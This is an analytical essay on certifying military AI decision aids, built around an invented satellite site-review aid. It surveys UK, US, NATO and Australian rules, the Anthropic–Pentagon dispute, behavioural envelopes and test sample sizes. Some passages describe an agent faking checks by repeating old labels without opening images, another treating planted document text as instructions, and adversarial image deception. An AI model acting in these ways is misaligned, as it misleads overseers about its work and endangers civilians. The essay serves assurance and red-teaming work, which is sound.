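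Who approves a system depends on a risk rating that combines impact and likelihood. Critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments, while moderate and minor risks stay within the organisation.

Assessors rate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. For a decision aid, the main control is usually the person reading the output. In the invented example, wrongly dismissed flags raised the number of changed sites left on the list from 0.4 to 2.3 a day. A project team that assumed no such dismissals could get a lower rating and a more junior approver. Whoever approves the rating should therefore first ask for evidence that the human check works.

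The directive requires projects to define the operating context, set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the consequences of failure. Projects must also show how the AI responds to foreseeable inputs outside its design, and analyse security threats, failures and hazards. They must analyse how work is divided between people and software, to show that humans remain accountable for the effects. For machine learning, the UK Ministry of Defence describes an independent team verifying the model on a separate dataset.

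One provision in the UK Ministry of Defence's directive covers AI that gives "advice" to an operator. Projects should identify the operator's other sources of information and where they come from, to show how much influence the AI may have. In an unofficial copy of the directive, this is a "should", meaning recommended practice, while many of the engineering demands are a "must". For decision aids the emphasis arguably ought to be the other way round, because a project can test a classifier thoroughly and still not know whether its users ever look at anything else.

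The directive sets no required error rate or sample size, so risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate. Projects that can't meet a requirement may tailor it after assessing the risk. The ministry's cover note calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were unfinished. The rule for systems in service is stricter. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, users must stop using it until the appropriate level has reviewed it.

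### What American rules cover

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

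Software that advises a person has no clear place in this scheme. If an officer approves a target that a program has proposed, the officer has arguably "selected" it, so the weapon counts as semi-autonomous however briefly the officer looked. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* likewise finds no obvious category for agents that propose courses of action. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but American officials have deliberately left that phrase vague, arguing that the right level depends on the setting.

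Even for weapons, the review has exceptions. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of it for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense (2023). A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it doesn't cover the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

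A presidential memorandum in mid-2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The deadline had passed by late October, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. A revision could extend the directive to software that nominates targets. An earlier defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any change to the directive.

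American testing rules cover more systems than the weapons directive does. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational testing, the intended users try a system in realistic conditions. The term "AI-enabled" is broad enough to include a decision aid, and the manual's parent instruction applies throughout the department. The instruction covers systems and services acquired by standard or non-standard routes, according to *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a summary from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. It is less clear whether the instruction covers tools that a command's own staff build in a fortnight, as US Transportation Command's staff reportedly did during the Iran war.

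The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier tests, done while designers can still change the product. It is guidance, so a programme may depart from it. A programme leader can also field a decision aid after testers report that it misled its users.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 pushed for speed. Gbele opens her article with his promise to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and build an "AI-first" force. The strategy listed test, evaluation and certification among the possible blockers, and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 and the testing manual are department policy, so the board could probably waive parts of them. The strategy also called for future AI contracts to allow "any lawful use".

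Congress, by contrast, used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 to tell the Pentagon to form a team that will write a common framework for assessing its AI models, due in 2027. The framework could become the closest American equivalent to a general standard for decision aids. Its value will depend on whether it covers the users as well as the models.

The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate committee's version of the fiscal year 2027 bill would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and operational test authority. The provision is less relevant here because it concerns uncrewed systems, and it was only in the Senate text. It would also give testing authority to the organisation that wants the equipment, which could make the findings less independent.

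### NATO's standard and Australia's method

NATO members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, among them lawfulness, traceability and reliability. In November 2024, the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still turning them into a certification standard for responsible AI, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry supports the work and planned to use the outcome in later versions of JSP 936. A shared standard would help most in a coalition, where a British officer may receive a target list that another country's software produced. But NATO members keep their own legal duties, and one of them could reject a system with a NATO certificate.

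Australia's approach began as research. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which government scientists and colleagues released in 2021, offers a checklist, a risk matrix and, for higher-risk projects, an assurance plan that the contractor writes. The method was advice rather than binding policy. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan applied it the same year to an imagined tactical command and control system. Such a paper exercise can show which questions designers need to answer, but not that a real system would pass.

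A risk matrix for the site-review aid might have one row for "analyst dismisses a correct flag". The row would name an owner, a measure to reduce the risk and the evidence that the measure works. If nobody would agree to own that row, the project would find this out before buying anything. The method's main contribution is to assign responsibility this early. It still needs error limits from elsewhere, since a contractor could complete every row for an aid that misses a third of changed sites.

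### Limits set by the supplier

A company can restrict what a military customer does with its software. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. In later negotiations it wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

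Both of Anthropic's limits would have allowed Claude to summarise intelligence or suggest targets to a person who then decided, so the dispute was not about decision support as such. Even if the company had won completely, the result would not have set an acceptable error rate or required anyone to check a target. The dispute matters for certification because a system's use can depend on contract terms that the approving official didn't write and on training that the official can't inspect.

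On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations, made under a defence procurement statute, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

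Much of the difference comes from the statutes' wording. The procurement statute concerns what an "adversary" might do to a system, while FASCSA covers "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority therefore required no malice, but the dissenting judge read FASCSA as requiring it.

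Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes government evidence that bears on reliability. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found that concern reasonable.

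*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, is more sceptical. It notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, the risk would apply to almost any commercial language model, since every developer trains its own product and most update it.

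A certifier would handle the same concern by testing the model. Testers can give it several hundred lawful staff tasks and count the refusals, and the certificate can set a limit on refusals and require a fallback for when the model declines. The judges didn't need this count because they were deciding whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable. Replacing the model also requires new tests, since the results for Claude don't transfer to its replacement.

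The legal position was still unsettled in early December 2026. The California injunction remained in force, but the Pentagon could use FASCSA to exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts, and had set a deadline of 30 September for ending all its Anthropic-related activities. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. No decision was publicly known by 4 December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

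OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon has accepted limits much like the two it refused to accept from Anthropic. The company's summary omits who decides whether a particular use breaks these limits, and an approving official would need to know that before relying on the model in an operation.

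### Who signs and who can refuse

| Decision | Who signs | On what evidence | For how long | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review, if a state applies it to the aid | The state's designated reviewer | Intended use, definitions, errors, time for verification | Until a significant change to the aid or its use | The state, on its reviewer's advice |
| British approval under JSP 936 | An authority set by the risk rating, up to ministers | Risk assessment, demonstrated performance, hazard analysis | No fixed term in the approval rules; yearly assurance statements | The approving authority; the receiving Responsible AI Senior Officer |
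| American review of certain autonomous weapons | Senior Pentagon officials | Test results, legal review, provision for human judgement | Until a significant modification | The reviewing officials, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review |
| American approval of a decision aid | An authorising official for security; a separate authority for fielding | Security assessment; operational tests where the manual applies | Security approval commonly lasts up to three years; no general term for fielding | Either official; a commander may also decline to use the aid |
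| NATO certification | Not settled as of November 2024 | A standard still in development | Not settled | Each member state |
| Australian method | The named owner of each risk | Checklist, risk matrix and, at higher risk, an assurance plan | No fixed term | The defence department, as buyer |
| Supplier's terms of use | The company and the military customer | Permitted and prohibited uses, usually without error rates | The life of the contract | Either party |

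## Writing down the behavioural envelope

British and American rules mostly leave each project to decide what its decision aid should do and how often it may be wrong. The project records those decisions in the behavioural envelope. Suppose a headquarters wants to certify the invented site-review aid and starts with the sentence "We trust the aid to identify outdated targets reliably." A tester could do little with this sentence because it doesn't define an outdated target or give a failure rate, and it applies equally to an image from yesterday and one from 2019. It also leaves out the analysts who act on the aid's marks.

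### Context, expectations and score

Researchers who build simulated pilots for military training write such statements formally, as behaviour envelopes. Phillips, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Envelopes for Defining Performance Metrics in Complex Scenarios*, credit the method to a 2015 paper by Jones, Wray and others. An envelope in this sense has three parts. The context describes the situation in which the envelope applies, including things an observer can't see, such as a pilot's current goal. The expectations are constraints that behaviour should meet in that situation. The scoring function grades how closely observed behaviour fits the expectations, instead of just passing or failing it.

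The method adapts a practice from software engineering, in which engineers insert assertions such as "velocity must be greater than zero here" and a monitor reports violations. Assertions are useful even if they cover only part of a program, so engineers can concentrate on the parts where a mistake would matter most. But an assertion applies at a definite point in the code, and there is no such point for a pilot pursuing several goals at once, so the method uses the context instead. The score is graded because a choice between competing goals is seldom simply right or wrong.

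Phillips and colleagues work through an example in which four aircraft attack a ground target and the three missile sites around it, with one pilot assigned to each. The context includes an assumption that the briefing listed every threat. While that assumption holds, the pilots earn points for continuing to the release point, destroying their assigned targets and leaving by the planned route.

Three enemy aircraft arrive just after the first three pilots have left. The fourth pilot now earns points for withdrawing, which saves the aircraft, or loses a few for fighting on and being shot down. The other three lose points for keeping to the plan without protecting the fourth, although the paper does not treat that choice as definitely wrong. Because no single decision made the mission fail, Phillips and colleagues add an envelope for the whole group, which measures how far the timing of its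 fuel and weapons use was from the best possible.

The paper's abstract describes an analysis of many simulated defensive counter-air missions, in which aircraft defend an area against air attack, but the paper reports no results from them. Its worked example is a strike mission with scores described only as positive or negative, and its conclusion lists a library of envelopes and a body of data as future work. The formalism is a clear way to write expectations down, but the paper doesn't show that two experts would write the same envelope for a mission, or that missions with high scores tend to have good outcomes.

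A certifier can reuse the context and the expectations almost unchanged, but the graded score is less suitable. It lets good fuel management partly make up for a late turn, which is useful in a training debrief. In a certificate for the site-review aid, the same scoring would let having few false alarms make up for a missed school.

### What carries over from automated driving

Developers of automated cars can't test every journey either. They declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they intend the car to drive itself. A hypothetical motorway system might cover divided roads, daylight, dry weather and speeds up to 110 kilometres an hour. The developers then list the skills the car needs there, such as making room for merging traffic, and draw test scenarios from across the declared conditions.

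Richard and colleagues think C2 could borrow this approach because it gives testers something to measure coverage against. A tester can report how much of a declared set of conditions the tests covered, even though nobody can list everything that might happen in a campaign. They doubt that the approach will transfer completely. For a car, weather, road classes and speeds are fairly easy to state in advance. Military operations are harder to describe, and they include an enemy who can seek out the conditions in which the system works worst.

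Suppose, using invented figures, that an enemy paints play markings at 60 of the 392 unchanged sites on the invented aid's list, and the aid flags all 60. It also flags a tenth of the other unchanged sites and 7.6 of the 8 changed ones. The total is about 101 flags instead of the usual 47, and at 20 minutes each, analysts would need almost 34 hours to resolve them. The images are recent and clear and show the right region, so every condition borrowed from driving still holds, yet the false alarm rate has risen to 24%.

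Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, make the same point about civilian engineering methods in general, and call for adversarial testing before armed forces rely on them. The envelope can provide part of the answer by listing the deceptions that testers tried and setting a ceiling on daily flags. The ceiling would catch the painted playgrounds but not an enemy who put dummy launchers beside two civilian sites to provoke a strike, because that deception adds misses and no flags.

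### The site-review aid's envelope

The table fills in every field for the aid. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Re-checks 400 listed fixed sites once a day; never nominates new sites; never the sole basis for a strike |
| Operating conditions | One named region; no snow cover; a usable image for at least 380 sites; at most 72 flags a day; deceptions covered in testing: netting, decoy vehicles, painted markings |
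| Age and origin of inputs | Satellite images from two named suppliers, at most 30 days old, each with its date and source; the site's label and the date an analyst last compared it with an image |
| Permitted outputs | One mark per site, "confirmed" or "re-verify", with the image and a reason |
| Permitted tools | Read-only access to the image archive, the site list and analysts' remarks |
| Limit on missed changes | 5% of sites whose change to civilian use a trained analyst can see in the image supplied |
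| Limit on false alarms | 10% of unchanged sites, including those on which the aid abstains |
| Duty to abstain | Marks "re-verify: cannot judge" if the image is too old, undated or obscured by cloud, or if a remark about the site is unresolved |
| Recommendations per operator | At most 3 flags per analyst per hour; three analysts on eight-hour shifts |
| Operator qualification | Imagery analyst who has passed a test on the aid's known errors in the past 12 months |
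| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or any earlier change to the model, image suppliers or site categories |
| Owner | The head of target intelligence, by name, with authority to suspend use |
| Checks not performed | Changes since the image; activity hidden indoors; accuracy of coordinates; civilians nearby; each with a named office responsible |

The envelope's definition of a missed change excludes sites that changed after their latest image. Counting even one such site would put the day's miss rate at 12.5% or more, however good the aid was. Excluding them makes the limit a fair test of the software, but the sites stay on the list, so the envelope makes a named office responsible for looking at them again before a strike.

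A similar decision is needed on whether abstentions count as errors. Here they do, because otherwise developers could meet both limits by having the aid abstain on every difficult site. This means that 20 sites without a usable image use up about half of the day's allowance of 39 false alarms, which is why the aid needs images of at least 380 sites. Counting abstentions as errors might also lead developers to prefer that the aid guess. The duty to abstain therefore depends on facts anyone can check, such as the date of an image, not on the aid's own estimate of its confidence.

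The staffing figure also needs to account for daily variation. Two analysts who each resolve three flags an hour for eight hours can handle 48 flags. If the aid produces an average of 47 flags a day and its errors are independent, the count will exceed 48 on about two days in five. Errors with a shared cause, such as haze over a whole valley, would cluster and make the bad days worse. A third analyst raises the capacity to 72. Ordinary variation should almost never produce that many flags, so a higher count is a reasonable signal to stop and look for a cause.

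In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of human control, developed by a NATO team, that can help with the entries for operators. The dimensions are the user's freedom to choose, ability to change what the system does, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behaviour. Each is a matter of degree, and the paper sets no minimum for any of them, so whoever drafts an envelope has to set one. For the aid, the figure of three flags an hour addresses time to decide. The qualification test addresses prediction, since analysts look at archived images and say where the aid is likely to go wrong.

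Boardman and McNeish also discuss "nominal human control", in which a person is part of the process but has too little time or understanding to affect the result, and may take the blame for it. An envelope that required "human approval" without addressing workload or training would permit this.

Some fields of the envelope take more work to fill in when the system is an agent. The drafter of the aid's envelope can name two image suppliers, but an agent chooses sources as it runs, so nobody knows in advance exactly what it will read. The envelope can restrict the agent to named sources, but a document from one of them may still contain text that the agent treats as an instruction, and a check on the file's format won't find it. In Richard and colleagues' warship scenario, the system also passes its own earlier inferences to the next watch along with real observations, without distinguishing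 the two. An entry on the origin of data should therefore require each item to be labelled as an observation or an inference.

The list of tools also matters more, because an agent can do whatever its tools allow, whether or not a commander meant to authorise it. In another of their scenarios, an agent proposes two unit reassignments. One would move a maintenance unit between two support areas, and the other would move the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treated them as one category might try only the harmless one. A drafter would do better to group permitted outputs by what could happen if they were wrong.

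### Separate limits for misses and false alarms

A single accuracy figure would reward the wrong behaviour. A program that marked all 400 sites "confirmed" without analysing any images would miss all eight changed sites but still be 98% accurate, because the other 392 are unchanged. The invented aid, performing exactly at the limits of its certificate, would get about 360 marks right, or 90%.

A single limit of 10% on all errors would not help either. It would allow 40 errors a day, so the system could get all 8 changed sites wrong and still meet the limit. Changed sites are too rare to have much effect on any total that includes unchanged ones.

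A false alarm takes up about 20 minutes of an analyst's time, while a miss may leave a school on a strike list unnoticed, so the limit on misses has to be stricter. The aid still needs a limit on false alarms, since it could avoid every miss by flagging all 400 sites. That would create 133 hours of work a day and leave the analysts no better off than without the aid.

Drafters could instead combine the two errors into one score, with a heavy penalty for each miss. If a miss counted as much as 100 false alarms, an aid at its certificate limits would score about 79 penalty points a day. An aid that raised no false alarms but missed 0.79 changed sites a day would score the same while missing about twice as many civilian sites. The second aid would fail under separate limits because it exceeds the limit on misses.

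### Narrow and broad envelopes

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, gives a theoretical reason to keep envelopes narrow. He shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it meets a given standard of behaviour. The question becomes decidable only if designers limit what the agent can do. This result doesn't rule out checking a particular system, such as a classifier with two possible marks. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, adds that engineers can prove a system will stay within a safety envelope only when they fully know how it behaves over time. Nobody knows a war that well, so a decision aid's envelope will usually have to rely on measured error rates, which hold only for conditions like those in the tests.

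Averaging over a broad envelope also hides weak spots. Suppose the headquarters extended the invented aid to a neighbouring city, so that 2 of the 8 sites that changed each day were in the city and 6 were in open country. If the aid missed 20% of the urban changes and none of the rural ones, it would miss an average of 0.4 sites a day, or 5% of the total. It would meet its limit despite performing worst in the city, where a strike would probably endanger the most people.

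But narrow envelopes can create more work for people or tempt them to ignore the limits. If the aid's envelope covered only 250 of the 400 sites, analysts would have to check the other 150 by hand, which at 20 minutes each would take 50 hours a day. A headquarters that couldn't spare those hours would be tempted to run the aid on all 400 sites and treat the marks as equally good. The certificate would still be sound within the envelope, but it would not reflect how the headquarters used the aid.

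It is probably better to divide a broad envelope into parts, each with its own limits, and to add parts as evidence comes in. In the example above, the city would get its own 5% limit, and the aid would fail it. Phillips and colleagues recommend something similar for their envelopes, which can start coarse and gain detail where experts find them too vague. The drawback is that each part needs enough test cases of its own.

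### Rules on outputs and rules on process

The aid's error limits are rules on outputs, so a tester can check them by comparing each mark with the known status of the site, without knowing how the aid produced the mark. For a classifier, checking outputs is mostly enough, provided the inputs meet their conditions, because it takes no steps between the image and the mark that could have side effects.

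An agent may reach a correct answer in an unacceptable way. For example, if the invented aid were replaced by an agent with access to the target database, the agent could repeat each site's old label without opening an image. Because changed sites are rare, a supervisor who checked ten of its marks at random would find all ten correct about four times in five. The agent might also query a forbidden source or alter a record along the way. Richard and colleagues warn that grading only the final answer misses failures of this kind.

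A process rule constrains the trajectory directly. For this agent, it might read: "Before marking a site 'confirmed', open an image of that site taken in the past 30 days." A checker can compare the rule with a log of the agent's actions, even though the agent words its reports differently each time. Since an agent's behaviour varies between runs, the envelope may also have to state how often the agent must comply, for instance on at least 99% of runs. That tolerance is reasonable for opening an image, but for an irreversible action, such as deleting a record, a better rule would require a person's authorisation first.

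But following the process doesn't guarantee a good result. An agent can open the right image and misread it. Phillips and colleagues point out that the pilots in the strike example could all have followed their prescribed tactics and still failed the mission. Detailed process rules can also forbid a better method that their writers hadn't thought of. An agent's envelope therefore needs limits on its errors as well. It should include process rules only for steps whose omission would be dangerous or hard to detect from the answer.

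### Common drafting faults

Drafters like words such as "timely", "relevant" and "appropriate" because everyone can agree to them, but two testers can read them differently and reach opposite findings from the same data. Wray, Jones and Laird (2023), in *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence*, describe the rules that govern human conduct as "messy", meaning that they are often poorly defined, sometimes in conflict, and unclear about when they apply. People fill the gaps with judgement, but drafters have to fill them before a test. For example, a drafter could replace "The aid gives timely warning of relevant changes" with "By 06:00 each day, the aid marks every listed site using the latest image in the archive."

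Conflicts between entries are easy to miss because each entry looks sensible by itself. The invented aid's envelope allows three flags per analyst per hour, and the headquarters will presumably also want every flag resolved the same day. If one of the three analysts is ill on a day with 60 flags, the other two can resolve only 48. The envelope should state in advance what happens to the other 12 sites, so that the decision isn't left to a tired analyst at the end of a shift. The sites could, for instance, stay off the strike list until someone has checked them.

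Some conditions are clear but impossible to observe during operations. "The enemy is not using deception" is one. Another is the assumption in the strike example that the briefing listed every threat, which the pilots learned was false only after three of them had used their weapons. Such conditions cause no trouble in a simulator, where the evaluator can see every aircraft, but they do in the field. Drafters have to replace them with something staff can check, such as the age of an image or the number of flags, and accept that the substitute is imperfect. For example, an image taken two days ago meets the 30-day limit but can't show what changed yesterday.

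The same problem affects rules about an agent's reasons. Richard and colleagues describe a coordination system that reorders a force's priorities. It may do so because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the new list looks the same in both cases. A staff officer could not tell from the list alone whether the system had followed a rule that it "reprioritises only when the situation requires it". The envelope could require the system to attach the report that prompted each change, so that the officer can judge whether the report supports the change.

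The last fault is failing to state what the system doesn't check. Staff may then make assumptions like those some reportedly made about Maven, and a general warning to "exercise caution" wouldn't correct them. The invented aid's entry lists specific gaps, such as activity indoors and civilians nearby, and an office responsible for each.

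## How much testing a claim needs

The envelope for the hypothetical site-review aid allows it to miss at most 5% of changed sites. Suppose testers show it 20 changed sites from an archive and it flags all 20. An aid that missed 5% of such sites would still flag all 20 about 36% of the time, and one that missed 10% would do so about 12% of the time. The testers therefore need to use enough changed sites that an aid over its limit would rarely flag them all.

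### The zero-failure rule

The claim allows an error rate of at most p. If the aid misses exactly that share of changed sites, it gets any one changed site right with probability 1 − p. If its errors are independent, it gets n in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers conventionally accept a 5% chance of passing an aid whose error rate is p, so they choose n to make (1 − p)^n at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

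The formula gives 58.4 for a 5% limit, so the testers need 59 trials without a failure. Jose (2023), in a column on quality control, gives the same figure and calls the formula the success run theorem. A 1% limit needs 299 trials and a 0.1% limit needs 2,995. The number of trials is roughly 3 divided by p, so a claim ten times as strict needs about ten times as many.

Testers who get 59 successes in 59 trials can claim "with 95% confidence" that the miss rate is at most 5%. This means that an aid with a miss rate of 5% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

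The rule can reject good systems. An aid that misses only 1% of changed sites would complete the 59 trials without a miss just 55% of the time. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing one miss in a longer run. They add the probability of exactly one miss, np(1 − p)^(n−1), to the probability of none, and find the smallest n that brings the total to 0.05 or less. For a 5% limit, this requires 93 trials, and the aid with a 1% miss rate would pass 76% of the time. Reliability Analytics offers an online calculator that does this for any number of allowed misses.

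The testers have to choose between these tests beforehand. If they planned 59 trials, saw one miss and carried on to 93, an aid that misses exactly 5% of changed sites would pass about 7.5% of the time. Repeated attempts raise the chance of passing even more. If a developer submits ten such versions and the testers try each on a fresh set of 59 sites, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. A certifier should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

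### Finding enough changed sites

Of the 400 sites on the invented aid's list, 8 (2%) have changed. At that rate, testers would need about 2,950 ordinary entries to collect 59 changed sites. The aid gets through that many in just over a week, but they are mostly the same 400 sites, and flagging the same converted school eight mornings in a row counts as one success. Testers therefore enrich the sample by searching several years of archived images for sites that changed and putting far more of them in the test than a daily list would contain.

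Enrichment doesn't distort the miss rate, because testers calculate it from changed sites alone. But it does distort any figure that depends on the ratio of changed to unchanged sites, such as the share of flags that are correct. For an aid at its certificate limits, that share would be about 90% in a test with 59 changed and 59 unchanged sites, but only 16% on the daily list. Analysts who trained on the enriched set would greatly overestimate how often the daily flags are correct.

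Another problem is that an archive contains only the changes that somebody noticed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of changed sites are hard to recognise from above, and that the aid misses 40% of these and 1% of the others. Its real miss rate is 8.8%, but if the archive has none of the hard sites, the test will show a rate of 1%. Testers can check for this by picking listed sites at random and having analysts determine their present use from sources other than imagery. This is slow, since 98% of the sites will not have changed.

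The limit on false alarms needs a different test, because testers expect the aid to raise some. Unchanged sites are plentiful, so testers could use 392 of them. To claim a false-alarm rate of at most 10% with the same confidence, they could accept no more than 29 false alarms, or 7.4%.

### When errors come in groups

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) defines a success run as a series of independent tests without failure, but tests on sites from the same map are rarely independent. Ten sites in one valley may appear in the same satellite image, under the same haze, and an aid that misreads one is more likely to misread the rest.

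Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if the results in a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. For groups of m sites with correlation r, the variance of the average result is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent sites. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the test needs about 166 changed sites instead of 59.

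The multiplier describes the spread of an average, so it is only a rule of thumb, probably a cautious one, for a test that allows no failures. Under the beta-binomial, a common statistical model of clustered errors, the test would need only 110 sites. The multiplier's larger figure is safer because the testers don't know how the errors will cluster. They can't learn the correlation from a test without failures, so they have to estimate it from earlier tests in which the aid made mistakes.

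| Highest miss rate claimed | Changed sites needed, no misses | Ordinary entries needed at 2% | Changed sites needed in groups of ten, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 | 166 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 | 838 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 | 8,386 |

Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors can make an estimate look more certain than it is, even when the estimate is usable. A test report could mislead a certifier in this way if it gives the number of images but not the number of separate places and dates at which they were taken.

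### Choosing the cases

A random sample is the right basis for estimating an error rate, but an inefficient way to find faults. Richard and colleagues describe three standard techniques for finding more faults with fewer tests. One is partitioning, in which testers group inputs that the system should treat alike and try examples from each group. For the site-review aid, the groups might be schools, clinics, housing and warehouses.

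Boundary testing concentrates on the edges of these classes, where programmers often make mistakes. The aid's invented envelope accepts images up to 30 days old, so testers would try images that are 29, 30 and 31 days old. They would also give the aid usable images for 380 sites, the minimum, and then for 379.

Combinatorial testing looks for faults that appear only when two or more factors coincide. Suppose testers care about terrain, type of new use, time of day and haze, each with three settings. There are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of settings. Those nine tests can still miss a fault that depends on three settings. If the aid fails only on schools in cities under heavy haze, the tests have a one in three chance of including that combination.

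Testers should report these results separately from those of the random sample, because they don't give the error rate needed for the certificate. A set full of difficult boundary cases will produce more failures than ordinary work would, and a set with one easy example of each class may produce fewer. Partitioning works best for software with simple outputs, since a multi-step agent may handle two similar requests very differently.

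Dividing the envelope into regions requires more test sites. Five regions, each with its own 5% limit, would need 295 changed sites in total. An aid that missed 1% of changed sites in every region would have only about a 5% chance of passing all five zero-failure tests, so the testers would do better to use larger samples that allow a few failures.

A sample from one place may not represent another. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, give the example of software that identifies flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They recommend testing under varied conditions and telling users where the system performs well and where it performs badly.

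### Deceptive and degraded data

Random sampling also assumes that difficult cases turn up by chance, whereas an enemy can produce them deliberately. Suppose the invented aid fails whenever a certain pattern of shadows falls across a roof, which happens naturally at one site in 200. A random sample of 59 sites would include that pattern only about a quarter of the time, and the pattern would barely affect the overall error rate. An enemy who discovered it could recreate it with tarpaulins at every site on the list.

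In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked in the Pentagon's AI office, describe how an adversary may feed deceptive data to a decision aid, alter images slightly to fool a classifier, or corrupt training data. They call for red-teaming, in which specialists play the enemy and try to make the system fail. They also warn that separate test teams can leave gaps. Security testers may look for familiar weaknesses in the software and never try altered inputs, while a safety board checks the equipment and assumes that nobody has tampered with the inputs. The system then passes both reviews while still vulnerable to altered inputs.

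A red team's success rate means little on its own, because the team picks its own cases. Reporting effort is more useful, for example that two specialists with full access to the aid took nine days to find a trick that worked reliably. The report should also state what the specialists knew, since an enemy who has captured a copy of the software can search for weaknesses much faster. If the developers block that trick, the red team should try variations on it, because a narrow fix may stop only the original.

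Degraded data is easier to test systematically. Testers can take clear images and add haze in steps, lower the resolution or remove one supplier's feed. At each step they record how often the aid misses a change and how often it abstains. Ideally, abstentions rise before misses do. If the aid misses more than 5% of changes while still marking most sites "confirmed", its envelope needs a stricter rule on image quality.

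Dates need their own test because a 2019 image labelled with last week's date would pass the invented aid's 30-day check, whether an enemy changed the date or a clerk mistyped it. Testers can plant such images and see whether the process detects them, for instance by comparing the vegetation with the supposed season. The Minab strike reportedly involved images about seven years old, so this test would be worth running even without a threat of enemy deception.

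### From simulation to exercises and operations

Testers usually begin with archived data and simulations, where a trial costs little and they know the right answer. They can run thousands of cases, including ones too dangerous to stage. But a simulation's results depend on what its builders included. Kapusta and colleagues note that real conditions may differ significantly from training simulations, and that testers often can't collect enough data to cover every foreseeable use.

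Exercises add real units, radios and tired staff, but they produce far fewer trials than simulations. An exercise alone can therefore seldom show that an aid meets a strict limit on its error rate, but it can show that a simulation is wrong. Suppose the aid missed 2% of changed sites in simulation, then missed 3 of 20 in an exercise where officers had converted some buildings for the test. If the 2% rate held in the exercise, three or more misses would happen less than 1% of the time. Testers should then find out what the simulation omitted before running more trials in it.

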